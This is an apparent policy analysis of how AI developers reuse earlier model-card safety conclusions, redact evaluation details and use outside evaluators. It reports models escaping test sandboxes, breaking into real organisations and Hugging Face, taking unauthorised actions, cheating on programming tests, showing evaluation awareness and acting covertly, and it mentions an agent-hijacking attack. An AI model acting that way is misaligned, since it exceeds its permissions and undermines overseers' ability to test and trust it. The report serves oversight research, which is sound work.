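| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The exact version, the date of its full assessment, and the conclusion carried over | Model A, assessed in March, lacked the laboratory skill in question. It scored 30 per cent, and the line is 60 |
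| Differences | Changes in training, tools, safeguards, price and access | Four more weeks of training on programming, web search added, price halved, classifiers unchanged |
| Tests repeated | Which tests the developer ran on both versions, under what conditions, and which it skipped | The same 192 laboratory questions for both, without refusals and with each version's full tools. New jailbreak attempts and a full behavioural assessment for Model B. No new uplift study |
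| Margin | The largest acceptable increase, when the developer chose it, and the measured increase with its interval | At most 10 points, fixed before testing. Model B gained 2 points, with an interval from −3 to 7. It alone answered 14 questions correctly, and Model A alone answered 10 |
| Conditions for reassessment | The events that would end reliance on the earlier assessment | An interval reaching above 10 points, user fine-tuning, a jailbreak that works across many tasks, new doubts about Model A's assessment, or six months since that assessment |

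The developer should complete these entries separately for capabilities, safeguards and behaviour, because a reference model may be suitable for one but not another. Each entry should link to the part of the earlier card that it relies on. If the developer corrects the earlier card, it should check every card that depends on it and record the result in each one's changelog.

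## How have developers carried conclusions over in practice?

Anthropic published at least seven model cards between 28 May and 9 November 2026, roughly one every four weeks. The European Code suggests about the same length of time for one full assessment, so developers that release models at this pace have to reuse earlier conclusions. The table summarises four releases in which developers did this.

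| Release | Reference model | Tests repeated | Ground for carry-over | What readers could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Automated capability tests and a light behavioural check | The change was too small to require a full assessment | The increase in effective compute |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Mythos 5 for weapons and AI research, Fable 5 for alignment | Automated biology tests, cyber tests and a full behavioural assessment | Opus 5 was no more capable overall | Whether Opus 5 was really weaker in biology |
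| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Capability, cyber and behavioural tests | The differences were modest and the same weaknesses remained | Anthropic's internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Those where OpenAI expected a difference | The underlying model was the same | How far Pro had improved on the previous Pro model |

### Claude Opus 4.1, a small update

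Opus 4.1 came out less than three months after Opus 4. Anthropic's policy at the time required a new full assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) states that Opus 4.1 met neither condition, but gives no figure for the increase in compute.

Anthropic ran automated tests on Opus 4.1 anyway. It left out uplift trials, expert red-teaming, its staff survey and new tests by government partners, and argued that outsiders' assessments of Opus 4 were still relevant. Opus 4.1 kept Opus 4's precautionary ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic needed to support the claim that the new model remained below the next level, ASL-4.

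The evidence for this was fairly good, because on four of six computational biology tasks both models scored below the threshold under which Anthropic's partners considered a model clearly unable to do the work. Anthropic instead emphasised that the differences between the models were insignificant, which is a weaker reason for confidence. On a test of creative biology, Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 and Opus 4 scored 0.47, each with a margin of 0.09. If those are 95 per cent margins from independent runs, the true change could be anything from a fall of 0.12 to a rise of 0.14.

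Opus 4.1, a small update to Opus 4, solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard programming problems, compared with 16.6 for Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold was 21, and two more updates with the same gain would have crossed it.

### Claude Opus 5, judged by a stronger model

Opus 5 was far more capable than its direct predecessor, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could not apply Opus 4.8's clean results to it. Instead, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Mythos 5, which it had already judged to fall below CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. If Opus 5 was no more capable than Mythos 5, it was also below the threshold. Anthropic had used the same kind of argument for Opus 4.8 in May and for Sonnet 5 in June.

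Anthropic gave the comparison as its reason for running only automated biology tests on Opus 5, without red-teaming or uplift trials. But those tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the virology troubleshooting test, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. It was also slightly better at designing RNA sequences from unpublished data, but only when the models could not study earlier attempts. It matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting which altered virus shells would assemble correctly.

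Anthropic based its view that Mythos 5 was stronger on a small experiment. It asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour protein-design project with a budget of $10,000. The goal was 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. In one run, it gave up on telling the two targets apart and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other, it produced nothing and went silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributed both results to the model's habit of endlessly checking its own work, which it had also seen in other tasks.

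Three runs are very little evidence. If each model had a 50% chance of finishing a run, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that Mythos 5 would succeed and both Opus 5 runs would fail. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi raised a different objection, that a competent user would not let a model idle for eight hours and could compensate for its bad habits with better instructions or more attempts, since Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5. thezvi also suspected that Anthropic had set the model's effort too high. If so, the experiment measured poor elicitation as well as weak ability.

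The CB-2 verdict can still hold despite this objection, because Opus 5 only had to be no stronger than Mythos 5. The choice of safeguards is harder to defend. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the biological protections of Opus 4.8, which were lighter than those on Fable 5, and thezvi asked why Fable needed its biology classifiers if Opus 5 didn't. An uplift trial might have answered that question, but Anthropic had justified not running one by comparing Opus 5 with Mythos 5.

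The cyber comparison was much better. Anthropic ran Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench with the same number of attempts. Opus 5 produced a complete attack in 99 of 410 attempts, Mythos 5 in 132 and Opus 4.8 in 2. Readers can see that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 but much closer to it than to Opus 4.8, the model Opus 5 replaced.

For automated AI research, Anthropic compared the models on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, which Anthropic called statistically indistinguishable. If the errors are independent, the real gap could be anywhere from about 5 points in favour of Mythos 5 to about 7 in favour of Opus 5. A five-point gap would be large; in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi equates it with roughly a doubling of the chance of success at a given task. Anthropic relied more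 on its staff's experience that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, and on internal measures of research speed, which it publishes only in part for competitive reasons.

### When the threshold moves

The meaning of "not reached" can also change between cards. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objected that Anthropic had made the CB-2 threshold harder to reach. The threshold used to concern models that could significantly help people develop novel weapons, but now a model has to be able to stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. In its policy, Anthropic called this change a revision, but in the Opus 4.8 card it called it a clarification.

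The new wording may be better, but the February and July verdicts are answers to two different questions. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed the changes to this threshold and to the one for automated AI research. A card that carries over a verdict from before such a change should state whether the reference model would also have passed under the old wording.

Opus 5.5 followed two months after Opus 5. Anthropic treated it as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but not CB-2. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Pointing to specific weaknesses is a stronger argument than comparing total scores, because readers can see what a model would still have to get better at. Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1,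 so the exact verdict mattered less than it had for Opus 5.

The approach still allows a long series of modest differences. In a later exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably still below CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have put it above. Since the estimate nearly doubled in seven weeks without changing the verdict, the developer needs to publish a threshold for it.

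Outside testing of Opus 5.5 supported only part of the assessment. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to judge whether the model was dramatically speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Anthropic described the external findings as consistent with its conclusion on AI research, but that support does not extend to the conclusion on biology.

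### GPT-5.5 Pro and the effect of extra computation

According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with vastly more computing power, and OpenAI tests Pro separately only where it thinks the extra computation matters. thezvi considers this fine in most cases. A model's political bias, for instance, probably doesn't depend much on how long it thinks.

The argument fails when the conclusion is that the model can't do something. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 fell short of its Critical threshold for cyberattacks. But a model that fails with one compute budget may succeed with a larger one, and Pro outperformed GPT-5.5 by a wide margin on many of OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. If scores are still rising with compute, a finding that the standard model lacks a capability doesn't cover Pro, and the developer has to test Pro at the largest compute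 budget it sells.

Extra computation can also weaken a conclusion about behaviour. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions once in every 1,000 actions. It will do so at least once in about 5 per cent of 50-action tasks and 63 per cent of 1,000-action tasks, even though its rate per action is the same. A card for a product that works longer should therefore report how often whole tasks go wrong and how many actions those tasks involve.

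OpenAI published separate Pro results for many of these tests, which is better than assuming that the two products are alike. But thezvi points out that the charts compared GPT-5.5 Pro with GPT-5.4 Thinking and left out GPT-5.4 Pro. Readers therefore could not separate the improvement in the model from the effect of the larger budget. Including GPT-5.4 Pro would have shown how quickly the most dangerous configuration was improving.

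### Smaller and interim Gemini models

Under Google's framework, a smaller or interim model can rely on an earlier assessment unless it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The 2026 card for Gemini 3.7 Flash already relies on the 3.6 Flash card for known limitations and acceptable uses. Carrying over this information is fairly harmless, but a card could also refer to an earlier one for a conclusion about weapons. A reader would then have to trace the references back to the model that Google tested and check at each step that the newer model was no more capable.

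A new model's smaller size is not enough to justify carrying over conclusions from a larger, older one. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash about seven months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a small new model can overtake a large old one in that time. Anthropic's Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the company's capability index within two months, despite belonging to a cheaper class of model. An interim Gemini card should therefore name the model that was assessed and give both models' scores on a few tests for each danger.

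### Why a cautious label is easier to inherit

OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in biology and cybersecurity. The biology results were mixed. The score on TroubleshootingBench rose from 36 to 50 per cent, above the experts' 36 per cent, and the score on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting rose from 72 to 82 per cent. But GPT-5.5 did somewhat worse than GPT-5.4 on virology troubleshooting and laboratory protocols. Its score on a protein-binding test also fell, from 3.5 to 0.4 per cent.

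A developer that had to prove each new model dangerous from scratch might have hesitated to apply a High label based on such results. Keeping the label requires much less evidence, because a few lower scores don't show that the capability has gone. OpenAI assessed Astra five months later, got mixed biology results again, and again applied the label as a precaution.

Anthropic explicitly based its protections for Opus 5 on its earlier decision about Sonnet 4.6. It found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 had reached the CB-1 threshold. But it had already treated Sonnet 4.6 as having reached it, and Opus 5 was broadly more capable, so Anthropic applied the corresponding protections without settling the question. This reasoning gets safer as models improve. If Sonnet 4.6 had the capability, a stronger model very probably has it too, and if it didn't, the stronger model may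 have acquired it.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability becomes less reliable for its successors with each improvement. Inferring that Opus 5 lacks a capability because Mythos 5 lacks it depends on Opus 5 being no stronger, on Anthropic having measured that correctly, and on the original finding being right. An error in any of these could lead Anthropic to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

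A mistakenly cautious label also burdens legitimate users. According to thezvi, Fable's classifiers intervened in 42 per cent of cases on one demanding benchmark, while those on Opus 5 intervened in 5 per cent. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic later cut Fable's blocks by about 55 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.2 and claimed that the safeguards were as robust as before. If that claim is right, many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

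Carrying over precautions from an earlier model can also make developers less curious about what the new one can do. Anthropic says it may discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. That saves effort, but the same measurements would show how fast the model is approaching the next threshold, where the existing safeguards may not be enough. Developers should therefore keep publishing the scores even after they stop debating whether a model has crossed the current threshold.

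### From "very low" to "low"

In the Opus 5 card of 24 July, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low, though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. It based this rating on its rating of Fable 5. In the Opus 5.5 card of 22 September, it rated the risk as "low".

Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report because of new information about its models and its ability to assess them, not because Opus 5.5 had behaved worse. On 30 July, Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 and two other models broke into three real organisations during badly configured tests. In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty following its incident disclosures.

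Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the incidents cast doubt on the model whose rating had been carried over to Opus 5, six days after the Opus 5 card came out. Someone who read only that card would still have seen the risk described as very low. The main danger of carrying over a low risk rating is that when the evidence for the reference model weakens, every conclusion that depends on it weakens too, but the later cards don't update automatically.

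Opus 5.5 behaved better on the tests Anthropic reported. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the model achieved the best scores so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and that Anthropic extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Results from another test, reported by Help Net Security, suggest how large the difference was. Anthropic put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated test environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files placed outside it.

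| Model | Release | Misalignment risk in its card | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Very low | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Low | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Low | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | Low | 3.1% |

The model with the most reassuring rating escaped about 12 times as often as Opus 5.5. The ratings and escape percentages measure different things, since a rating also covers what a model could do and how well Anthropic could stop it. The percentages are also weak evidence about ordinary work, because most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Even so, Opus 5.5 was better behaved than Mythos 5, and readers who took its "low" rating to mean the opposite would have been wrong.

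The last row is the most relevant to carrying conclusions over. The rate fell by a factor of nearly seven in the ten weeks between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. A developer that assumed the old rate still held would have been badly wrong, and the next change could be for the worse. Some of the fall may not be real, because evaluation awareness (suspicion of being tested) was also more common in Mythos 5.2 than in other recent Claude models.

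Anthropic argues its case for Mythos 5.2 by stating what has changed in eight earlier claims, five of which it left as they were. The model was better at acting covertly, which weakened some of the supporting claims, but Anthropic considered the conclusion justified without them. thezvi likes this format and accepts the conclusion for now, but worries that it will keep arguments in use for too long "as each marginal change is written off". Anthropic could reduce this risk by stating in advance which combination of weakened claims would make it abandon the conclusion.

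### GPT-6.1 Astra, where the conclusion did not carry over

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release because, in internal tests, the new model sometimes took actions it was not authorised to take.

OpenAI might have released GPT-6.1 Astra if it had repeated only its capability tests and carried over its conclusions about behaviour from the model's predecessor. Astra looked like a good candidate for this because it came from the same model line, only weeks after the predecessor had been extensively tested. But a benchmark score shows only whether a model can complete a task, so a model that exceeds its authority to complete the task may score as well as one that doesn't, or higher.

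Outsiders don't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, or whether GPT-6 Astra would have passed the same tests. Further training may have made the new model worse. OpenAI may instead have written better tests or become less tolerant of failures. If the tests were better, the obvious next step would be to run them on GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. A failure by a new version is a reason to re-examine the reference model as well as to delay the release.

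The case supports running new behavioural tests on every final version, with the tools and permissions it will have when deployed. OpenAI's decision also shows that such tests can stop a release, which makes them more informative than a check that no model has ever failed.

### Corrections to published cards

Developers who carry conclusions over rely on earlier results, and some of those results turn out to be wrong. While preparing the Opus 4.1 addendum, Anthropic found an error in the Claude 4 card's results for a test in which models were told not to cheat on programming tasks that could not be solved honestly. Opus 4 had cheated 19 per cent of the time, not 5 per cent as the card reported.

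Opus 4.1 cheated on 18 per cent of these tasks, about the same as the corrected figure for its reference model. The published figure was too low and would have made Opus 4.1 seem more than three times as likely to cheat as the reference model. An error in the other direction would have been more dangerous, because it could have hidden a real increase in cheating.

Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 card itself on 2 September 2025, four weeks after publishing the addendum. The card's changelog entry mentions only the programming test. But the addendum also corrected the card's scores on two criteria in a test of whether models can design DNA that evades gene-synthesis companies' screening. Anthropic should have listed that correction in the changelog too, because it is directly relevant to biological weapons.

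Most corrections are small. Anthropic changed one Opus 4.6 score from 70.7 to 70.6 per cent, and in the Opus 4.8 card it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget". The second change matters because testing a later model with a million-token limit would not have matched the original conditions.

In February 2026, Anthropic corrected the Opus 4.6 card's description of an earlier promise. The first version referred to sabotage reports for "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the corrected version refers to "all future frontier models". Anthropic explained that the new wording matched the original commitment. The added word could exclude a model that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but no longer counts as frontier. Only readers who check the changelog will know that the card once described a broader promise.

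Sometimes a developer changes its position in a different document. In the card accompanying *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic concluded that the new model had not reached its threshold for automated AI research. According to thezvi, the company updated its S-1 (the document a firm files before selling shares to the public) one day later to say it had determined that the threshold was met.

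The two statements can both be true. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a sufficient acceleration, and in the S-1 it cited what it expected from future models. But the card's evidence was already close to the threshold, which was a doubling of the speed of progress. Anthropic estimated that its progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28. thezvi argues that such an estimate can't rule out that the threshold had been reached. The developer of the next model will need to know which conclusion it is carrying over, so the card should have a dated entry that points to the later determination.

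## What can be left out of a public card, and who can check it?

Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave part of a test out of a public card. The details might help an attacker, spoil the test, reveal a trade secret or draw attention to a weakness. Each reason justifies less secrecy than a developer might like. Developers can still give much of the omitted material to an outside body, which can tell readers whether it supports the card's conclusions.

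### Reasons for withholding

An information hazard is true information that could help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues give as examples detailed advice on acquiring a chemical or biological weapon, instructions for a critical part of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. The hazard is mostly in a test's questions and answers. A developer can publish the number of questions, the experts' average score and the graders' qualifications, because these wouldn't help anyone grow a virus.

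Developers can publish even a dangerous question in redacted form. One of STREAM's sample questions asks for a protocol to enhance a pathogen through genetic modification. The imaginary developer blacks out the pathogen, the characteristic to enhance and the steps of the answer, but notes that the protocol has four steps and is about 600 words long. Readers can see that the model had to plan a whole procedure, whereas they could not tell whether Anthropic's private weapons test for Claude Opus 4 required this.

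Test questions can also leak into training data. If a later model has seen the answers, its score partly measures memory, and the test becomes less useful to everyone. Developers therefore have a reason to keep most questions secret, but they can publish one or two and remove them from future versions of the test. Once a test is saturated, the developer loses little by publishing all of its harmless questions.

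Trade secrets include training data and methods, and sometimes the elicitation techniques behind a high score. Outsiders should be most suspicious of trade secrecy as a reason for leaving information out, because it protects the developer rather than the public. Information that a company considers crucial intellectual property may also be relevant to a model's risks, and this has led to disputes between developers and evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A developer can keep its fine-tuning recipe secret and still report how many hours its staff spent on elicitation and how far the score rose as a result.

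Finally, a card can create an attention hazard by showing attackers where to look. This is a strong reason to withhold an unfixed weakness, but a weak reason once it has been fixed. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and that the resulting attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, and then described them publicly.

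### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the AI industry's own guidance on what to withhold, sorts the information from a biological evaluation by how widely a developer should share it.

| Tier | Audience | What belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | Research question, field of biology, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested\*, sample tasks\*, method of analysis\*, main findings\*, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
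| 2. Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | Full threat models\*, detailed methods, detailed analysis and interpretation of results\*, elicitation techniques\* |
| 3. Private | The developer and, where the information affects their decisions, evaluators and government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*, training data, private test sets |

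An asterisk means the tier may depend on the result. For example, a developer would normally name the model it tested, but might not if the test had revealed a flaw that could significantly increase biological risks. The Forum would allow a vulnerability to be shared more widely after it is fixed or after a preset period, such as 12 months.

The tiers are deliberately cautious, and information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that this will do no harm. That is sensible for dangerous instructions, but the second tier also contains much of what an outsider would need to dispute a conclusion. The Forum recommends sharing the detailed methods of uplift studies only within trusted networks or keeping them private. Yet Hong and colleagues published a detailed account of their trial with novices, and readers needed those details to see how little the headline result ruled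 out. A developer can usually describe the procedure that participants carry out if it is harmless.

Many experts wanted elicitation techniques in the public tier, but the Forum's members and advisers did not agree enough to put them there. Some also argued that a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model *lacks* a capability. This is a good rule, because such a claim needs close scrutiny and the test results are less useful to an attacker. The case for publishing little beyond the risk level is stronger when a model has crossed a threshold.

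Making disclosure depend on results can reveal those results. If a developer prints a sample answer whenever the results are reassuring and omits it otherwise, readers can guess the result from the omission. A developer can reduce this problem by deciding before the test what it will normally publish, and by marking every later omission with a reason.

### Letting an outsider vouch for the missing details

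STREAM (McCaslin et al.) lets a card omit sensitive information without losing points if the card confirms that the developer shared the omitted information with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides a statement about it. STREAM flags the criteria most likely to need such a statement, but developers may use one wherever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest.

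Readers would learn almost nothing from a line saying that an institute "reviewed our evaluations", since the review could have been a single phone call. Two statements by METR are more useful. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, METR found that Anthropic's public reasons justified the redactions on balance, and that the public version marked them accurately. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions.

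The first statement is about whether the company had good reasons to hide something, and the second is about whether the hidden material matters to the conclusion. Readers need to know both, because a developer could have an excellent reason for redacting the one fact that undermines its case. A statement that covered both might read like this:

> We read the full elicitation method for the virology test, including the fine-tuning data, and 200 transcripts from the released version of the model. The testers gave the model at least as much help as a realistic attacker could. We did not repeat the test. The details omitted from the card could help an attacker, and nothing in them weakens the card's conclusion. The company did not pay us. It checked this statement for confidential information but had no right to change our findings.

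This invented statement identifies the material and the model version, gives a judgement that could have gone the other way, and specifies what nobody checked and what influence the company had. The outside body should sign and date the statement and publish it on its own website, so that the developer can't quote only the favourable part.

Sharing confidential information with outsiders gives attackers another target. METR monitors its systems for unauthorised access and tests its security at least once a year (METR, 2026). Even so, METR's *Updates* records two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers could let reviewers read the most dangerous details on company premises instead of sending them copies.

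### What readers should know about the evaluator

An outside test can be as hard to interpret as a developer's own. If an evaluator found no dangerous capability, readers need to know whether it spent two days or two months looking, and whether the model was refusing to answer. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for this context. Evaluators would justify their choices, state their assumptions and limitations, and report six kinds of information. The paper also examines what developers and outsiders disclosed in 20 reports on advanced AI systems published between October 2023 and February 2025.

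| Information | What to disclose | What the 20 reports disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Expertise, background and possible biases | Expertise in 12, background in 3 |
| What they tested | Scope, purpose and the conditions under which the results expire | Scope in all 20, expiry conditions in none |
| How they tested | Procedure and how to interpret the scores | At least a general account in all 20 |
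| Access and resources | Type of access, safeguards, computing power, time and funding | 7 |
| Integrity | How the evaluator was chosen and paid, and any conflicts of interest | 3 |
| Review | Independent checks and a way to submit corrections | Whether there was a review before publication in 4, a way to submit feedback or corrections in 5 |

Readers could usually learn what the testers did, but rarely what constraints they worked under or who set the terms. Even the three reports that covered integrity mostly described arrangements with the people who provided human baselines, not with the main evaluation team. Because expiry conditions are missing, a later card may carry over an outside test that no longer applies.

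Filling in an audit card takes time that a small evaluator might prefer to spend on testing, and readers can't easily verify the answers. But stating the length of access and the source of funding takes only a sentence or two.

### Access, time and control over publication

Some evaluators now disclose much more about their terms. The table shows four examples from 2025 and 2026. A chain of thought is a model's written reasoning.

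| Evaluator and product | Access and time | Published finding | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then tests of the released product | Two security flaws and a working attack | OpenAI described the findings in its own post |
| UK AISI, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Some versions with fewer safeguards, access to chains of thought, weekly meetings | More than a dozen vulnerability reports | OpenAI described the findings in its own post |
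| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought | No robust time horizon, but probably below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days | Consistent with Anthropic's conclusion on AI research, according to Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it |

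Evaluators usually get little time before a release. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' practices and found that no outside evaluator had more than three weeks of continuous access to GPT-5 before its release. Google DeepMind gave at least one evaluator between three and five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it didn't name its evaluators, and its own staff rated the severity of the evaluators' findings and wrote the reports. The Institute found no mention of outside testing by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Short tests are still common. Almost a year after the comparison, for example, METR had ten days with Opus 5.5. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous and their results less certain.

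Control over publication matters just as much, because favorable findings are less informative when the company could have blocked unfavorable ones. OpenAI had the final say on what went into the GPT-5 system card, including excerpts from outsiders' reports. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published its own post under a non-disclosure agreement. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check the post only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of that check. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

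The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report were better. The four companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, had no editorial control. Under such an agreement, a company can withhold facts but can't stop the evaluator from stating its overall view.

Money can also compromise an evaluator. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, which makes it less dependent on any one developer. But even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer to invite it back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) calls the resulting balance of power lopsided.

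### Can readers trust a card written by the seller?

A sceptic could say that none of this matters, because a company that profits from a model will describe it as safe whatever the format of its card. There are many precedents. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A longer report from Volkswagen would not have exposed the manipulation, because the additional figures would also have been false.

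Supporters of detailed cards reply that detail makes errors easier to find. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it knew how Anthropic had run its staff survey, so it could object to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. If Anthropic had disclosed only that conclusion, METR would have had much less to criticise.

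Detail in a public card is most useful for catching weak reasoning, missing baselines and flattering comparisons, and much less useful for catching wrong data. Anthropic itself found that the cheating rate in its Claude 4 card was wrong. An outsider would have needed the test records or access to the model to catch the error.

A model card can't prove that its developer is being honest, which is a reason to add outside checks. The card should still be specific, because specific claims make deception riskier. An employee, an auditor or a court can show that "We chose the 60 per cent cut-off on 3 March" is false, which they can't do with a vague claim such as "we tested the model rigorously".

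Outside checks also have scientific limits, so even an honest, independent evaluator can miss a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings of a test.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic says the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

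This would let them check what outsiders otherwise have to take on trust, such as whether a developer set a cut-off before seeing the scores, or whether any of its safety staff disagreed with a rating. It would also help with models that hide bad behaviour. If a new model misbehaves less often in tests, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR considers this impossible to settle with ordinary pre-release tests, because evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

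METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, shows the limits of short visits. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had six days on site over three visits. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

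Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI in keeping its pledge. By October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters. They don't have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly question the redactions as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

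Few other evaluators have such good terms. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. It also named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies already run a joint business group. But a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture may do good work, but it has more to lose than METR from an unwelcome finding.

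OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. This is far more access than most outside testers get, but each agreement has a narrow scope.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limit |
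|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without detection; six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, over six weeks | No publication of results about internal-only models |
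| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but argues that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge. The assessors can't look around and talk to colleagues as freely as employees can, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Both criticisms seem fair, though OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase and plans longer ones.

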